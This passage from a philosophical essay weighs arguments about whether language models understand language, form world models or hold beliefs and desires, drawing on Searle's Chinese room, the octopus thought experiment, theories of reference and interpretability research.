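According to the systems reply to Searle, the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the sheets of paper, and it is the whole system that understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

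This answer is weaker than it looks because, as critics such as Jack Copeland have pointed out, the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that nothing inside him understands it. He can report only what he himself understands, and the memorised program might support a second understander whose thoughts he can't access. Searle found this absurd, but part of it seems reasonable in the pebble version, where the man, the bowl and the rules together keep track of the walker, although the man does not. The disagreement is then about whether keeping track of something in a rich enough way is understanding it.

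According to the robot reply, a computer would understand if it controlled a robot with a camera and arms, because its symbol for a hamburger would occur when it saw hamburgers and would help it pick them up. Searle replied that this already gives up the claim that running a program is enough for understanding. He also denied that adding a camera and arms would help. If he were inside the robot, some of the symbols he received would come from the camera and some of those he sent out would move the arms, but he wouldn't know that either. Here again he considers only what the man inside knows. Someone who combines the robot reply with the systems reply can say that the robot as a whole understands, partly because of its links with the world. Searle conceded that we would credit such a robot with a mind if we knew nothing more about it, but he thought we would stop doing so once we learned that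 it was running a program.

We have reason to doubt our reaction to Searle's Chinese room. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each token. At one operation a second, Searle would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token. This doesn't refute him, but nobody has any experience of such a process, or of Block's lookup table.

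Searle accepted that a machine can understand, since he regarded the brain as a machine. He thought that understanding depends on the brain's particular causal powers and that a simulation need not have them, just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But some simulations do produce the real thing, as when a program that simulates a person adding 36 and 59 actually adds them. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition, and the Chinese room thought experiment does not settle the question.

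### The octopus and the catapult

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a related objection to language models in 2020. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language, such as marks on a page, cannot learn its meaning, because nothing in its training connects the marks to the world. Goldstein and Levinstein retell Bender and Koller's main example in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus listens in and learns to imitate one of them. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it to the other. The octopus has never seen a catapult, or even a tree, so the objection holds that it cannot understand what a catapult is or predict how one works.

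Stevan Harnad described a similar problem in 1990. Someone who tries to learn a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language goes from one unknown word to another without ever reaching the things the words stand for.

Unlike Searle's argument, this argument depends on what a system was trained on, so it does not apply in the same way to models trained on images as well as text. Goldstein and Levinstein call it fragile for that reason. Adding images would not affect Searle's argument, because the man in the room would receive them as more symbols.

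The claim that the octopus will fail is partly a prediction, and Goldstein and Levinstein doubt it. A clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what sort of world would produce such messages, much as scientists do about things too small to see. They cite a 2024 experiment by Shai and colleagues, who trained networks on the outputs of processes with hidden states. The networks' activity came to encode how probable each hidden state was, given the outputs so far. This supports the claim that a system can learn about the source of its data without observing it, although a small artificial process is much simpler than an island. Goldstein and Levinstein say it is unclear whether the octopus represents the catapult, because the story does not specify what goes on inside the octopus.

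Other replies start from theories of meaning. Millière and Buckner separate those that appeal to causal links from those that appeal to structure. The causal replies draw on Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who argued that a name refers to someone through a chain of use that goes back to the original naming. A person who knows only that Feynman was some physicist can still talk about Feynman. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that a language model's words could refer in the same way, since the model learned them from people whose words already referred to things.

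One difficulty is that Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. Some philosophers answer that the way people design these models serves the same purpose, or that the requirement is too strict. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald raise a further problem. Language models seem able to name new things, such as the parts of a picture they have just drawn with keyboard characters, and no earlier speaker can have passed those names on.

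Even if the causal reply succeeds, it shows only that the words have meaning, not that the system understands them. The same kind of causal chain makes Searle's answers in the room about a hamburger, but he doesn't know that they are. Goldstein and Levinstein make the same distinction with a person who reads French aloud without knowing the language, and whose sentences may have meaning even though the person doesn't understand them.

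The structural replies are more relevant to understanding. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful even though no such machine exists, and text contains a lot of evidence about how such concepts are related.

In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether GPT-3, which had learned only from text, had a structure of this sort for directions. They gave it grids of zeros containing a single 1, with examples labelling the position of the 1. After examples of only some directions, such as north and east, the model could label the others. It could still do this when the researchers rotated the whole scheme, so it was not just repeating familiar labels. It seems to have learned from text how the directions are related, and needed only a few examples to connect them to the grid.

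But structure alone does not determine what a model is about. The corridor counter would work just as well for a lift that serves five floors. If its number stands for the walker's position, that must be because its inputs come from the walker or because somebody uses it that way. The causal and structural replies therefore have to be combined. Together they make a reasonable case that a system trained on text can represent the world, but they don't show that representing the world is enough for understanding it.

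### Seeing connections

Beckmann and Queloz think having a model can be enough for some kinds of understanding. They start from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in "seeing connections", and they distinguish three grades of understanding by what a system connects.

At the lowest grade, understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that occurred with descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and with pictures of it. When they amplified this activity, the model brought up the bridge. The activity was strongest only for that bridge, so it did not represent bridges or landmarks in general. The researchers found it with a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that redescribes a model's activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Beckmann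 and Queloz acknowledge that this method is controversial and can pick out statistical accidents.

In the second grade of understanding, a model connects things by facts about the world. When Claude 3.5 completes the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", at least two pathways contribute. One responds to "plays" and "sport" and favours sports in general. The other responds to the name, favours basketball and suppresses the alternatives. Facts like this stay fixed after training, so Beckmann and Queloz also cite Othello-GPT, whose record of the board changes with each move.

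At the highest grade, a system connects many facts by a principle, and the main evidence for this is the small network that learned to add by rotation. Beckmann and Queloz do not count every general procedure as understanding a principle. Many language models contain a mechanism that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. If "Michael Jordan" appears early in a text, the mechanism can complete a later "Michael" with "Jordan". It works even on random sequences, but Beckmann and Queloz exclude it because it does not connect any facts.

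The examples fit the definitions, but it is less clear that the grades form a single scale. The strongest candidate for the highest grade is a network that can only find remainders after division by 113. It would be strange to conclude that this network understands more than a language model that can explain what a remainder is but adds with a patchwork of rules.

Beckmann and Queloz consider the possible objection that language models often use a patchwork of many overlapping mechanisms at once, whereas philosophers have long associated deep understanding with explaining a lot by a little. They reply that people need simple principles because they can hold so little in mind, and that a machine without this limit can understand in a more complicated way. This reply is incomplete, because simple principles also tend to apply more widely. Carrying the one, for example, works for more sums than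 Claude 3.5's rough estimates do. A model that relies on a patchwork may therefore understand less, and not only differently.

Searle could carry out the rotation procedure with a table of cosines and never learn that his symbols stood for numbers. Beckmann and Queloz treat the right internal organisation as a form of understanding, whereas Searle denies that any organisation of symbols is enough, so their evidence does not rebut his argument. They would like to replace the question of whether language models understand with that of how the models' "strange minds" work.

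### Dominoes, proofs and atoms

Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, object to equating understanding with having a world model, which they define as an internal representation of objects, their states and the rules by which these change. They present three cases from philosophical writing in which they argue that a world model leaves out what matters for understanding. They do not define understanding or claim that machines can't have it.

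The first is a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall, which Douglas Hofstadter imagined in 2007. To find out whether 641 is prime, someone lines up 641 dominoes at the entrance and tips over the first. One row of dominoes falls if the machine finds a divisor, and a different row falls if it finds none. Suppose an observer asks why a certain domino in the divisor row never fell. Using a model that tracks every domino, the observer could answer that none of its neighbours fell. Gupta and Pruthi say the real explanation is that 641 is prime, and that no amount of tracking dominoes will reveal this.

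They are right about that model, but a person can also have a model of what the machine computes rather than of its parts. She can divide 641 by the nine primes up to 23, find that none of them goes in exactly, and predict which row will fall. Her prediction will still hold if somebody rebuilds the machine to a different design, whereas the tracker will have to start again.

Gupta and Pruthi anticipate this reply. They say that if a model's states can include any abstract fact, then it can accommodate any example of understanding, and the claim that understanding requires a world model becomes impossible to refute. This would be a fair complaint about someone who added states after each failure, but it doesn't apply to someone who specifies the state in advance. A researcher could train a network to predict the last few dominoes, then run two tests that the network could fail: whether a simple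 readout of its activity shows if the number has a divisor, and whether changing that part of the activity changes the predicted row.

The second case concerns mathematical proofs. Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still feel they don't understand it until they see why the steps come in that order. Gupta and Pruthi illustrate this with Don Zagier's one-sentence 1990 proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares.

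The case of 13 illustrates the proof. Three triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) satisfy x² + 4yz = 13, namely (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Zagier gives a complicated rule that pairs the second with the third and leaves the first on its own. For any prime of this type, the rule leaves exactly one triple unpaired, so the number of triples is always odd. A simpler rule pairs triples by swapping y and z. Because the number of triples is odd, this swap must leave at least one of them unchanged, which means that its y equals its z. Here that triple is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 2².

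Each step is easy to check, but the proof does not show where the complicated rule came from. Gupta and Pruthi treat a world model of a proof as a record of its successive steps and the logical rules connecting them. A system could use such a model to verify the proof, but not to identify the key step, explain why anyone would try it or summarise the strategy. The philosopher Jeremy Avigad associates the last three abilities with understanding a proof.

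This case is stronger than the first, because checking a proof is different from understanding it. But a record of the steps is a model of the written proof, and someone might instead have a model of the numbers it is about. Such a person could explain that 7, which leaves a remainder of 3, has no triples, so there are none to leave unpaired. Poincaré also complained that the steps seem arbitrary to a reader who can't see the goal. A planner that searched for a proof would choose steps because of where they led, so it would have some of what he found missing. It would need a goal and a way of evaluating steps as well as a transition model, and to that extent Gupta and Pruthi are right that the model alone is not enough.

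The third case is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, in which electrons can occupy only certain orbits and an atom gives off light when an electron jumps to a lower one. Karl Popper held that nobody understands this theory without knowing what problem it solved. The problem was that heated gases give off light at a few sharp frequencies, which physicists could not explain if electrons could orbit at any distance. Gupta and Pruthi conclude that a system could picture the orbits and the jumps without understanding the theory.

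A working model contains more than a picture, which alone would be too little for understanding. In Bohr's hydrogen atom, the energy of orbit n is −13.6/n² electronvolts. A jump from the third orbit to the second releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9), or about 1.9 electronvolts, which is the energy of hydrogen's red line. A system that could use the model this way could derive the sharp lines from it. It might still not know that these lines had puzzled physicists, but that is a fact about the history of physics, not about atoms.

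Popper's example also shows that understanding a theory is different from understanding what it describes. Physicists have since abandoned Bohr's orbits, so a person can understand his theory perfectly and still have a false picture of the atom. Beckmann and Queloz, by contrast, connect understanding with grasping how things really are.

The three cases show that having a model of one thing does not guarantee understanding of another, such as what a machine computes, why a proof works or what a theory was for. They leave open whether understanding these other things requires anything beyond more models and the ability to use them.

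Millière and Buckner find a similar disagreement about whether language models reason. On demanding accounts, such as Paul Boghossian's, a person draws a conclusion from premises only if she takes them to support it. Other philosophers think this is too strict because it would rule out reasoning in animals and in most unconscious thinking. They require only that a system move from one representation to another in the right way. Poincaré's standard for understanding a proof is close to Boghossian's for reasoning, while Beckmann and Queloz's grades of understanding resemble the less demanding accounts. Some of the disagreement about understanding is therefore about how strictly to define the word.

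### Beliefs and desires

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, the states that people use to explain one another's behaviour. They divide this into two questions, whether the models represent the world and whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough.

On the first part, they survey five conditions from the philosophy of mind: a representation should carry information, affect behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents and result from some process of selection. Relying on much of the evidence from probes and interventions, they argue that language models meet all five. They add that the conditions come in degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly.

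Musker and Pavlick (2023) tested GPT-4's reasoning with stories about household objects. In one, Jane ties cloth to a stick to wipe up a spill, and John later uses it to wipe up another. They varied the object's structure, why someone made it and how someone used it, then asked GPT-4 how appropriate it was to call the object a mop. As with people, changing the structure or use affected the answers more than changing the reason it was made. This could mean that GPT-4 has a causal model of tools, but Musker and Pavlick hesitate to say so because they looked only at its answers.

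The second part of the question depends on what beliefs are. Interpretationists, including Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to explain its behaviour. Representationalists also require internal states that play the right role. For an interpretationist, an internal world model is not sufficient, because a system could have an excellent one and still behave too erratically to count as wanting anything. The model isn't necessary either, since Block's lookup table might count as having beliefs because of its outputs.

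Goldstein and Levinstein treat programming agents as some of the best evidence for goals in artificial systems. These agents break a task into parts, write code, test it and try again when it fails, so it is natural to describe them as wanting the program to work. But users set their goals, each session usually starts afresh, and their behaviour reflects a mixture of training and instructions with no clear order of priority. The first two points are not decisive, because an employee can want to finish a task that somebody else set, and the patient H.M. had beliefs although he could not form new memories of facts.

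They regard instability as the most serious problem. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, which makes it hard to attribute one set of goals to the model. They consider whether each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that one wants to win at chess and another to write a poem. Each agent could then have a consistent set of goals, but a change of answer within a single conversation would still count against this.

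Another objection draws on Grace Helton's argument that a belief must be able to change in response to evidence, since a language model's weights usually stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the model's activity still changes as it reads new information, so it could have beliefs for the length of a conversation even if what it stores in its weights does not count as belief.

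They conclude that language models have robust representations of the world, but leave open whether the models have the dispositions that beliefs and desires require. Millière and Buckner place this view between two extremes. At one extreme, some regard talk of a language model's beliefs as a category mistake, or at best a useful fiction. At the other, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that since these systems plainly answer questions, we should also accept that they have the beliefs and intentions that answering involves.

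If language models have beliefs, researchers cannot yet identify them reliably. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann propose that an internal state should count as a belief only if it is mostly accurate, fits logically with the system's other beliefs, can be read the same way across subjects and affects what the system does. They tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model treated a statement as true. When they added "not" to the statements, the probes did worse than chance, so the probes had probably learned to detect something that only tended to accompany truth. The Othello probes passed a stricter test, but a record of 64 squares is much easier to check than a general sense of what is true.

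Having a world model does not determine whether a system is conscious or whether its interests matter morally. According to Millière and Buckner, most philosophers and cognitive scientists who have considered the question think current language models are unlikely to be conscious. They point to the lack of feedback loops, a shared workspace for information or a living body, none of which a world model supplies. Goldstein and Levinstein connect moral status with desires, because frustrating what someone wants is one way to harm them, but they add that consciousness may also be necessary. A system can have a transition model without wanting any particular result.
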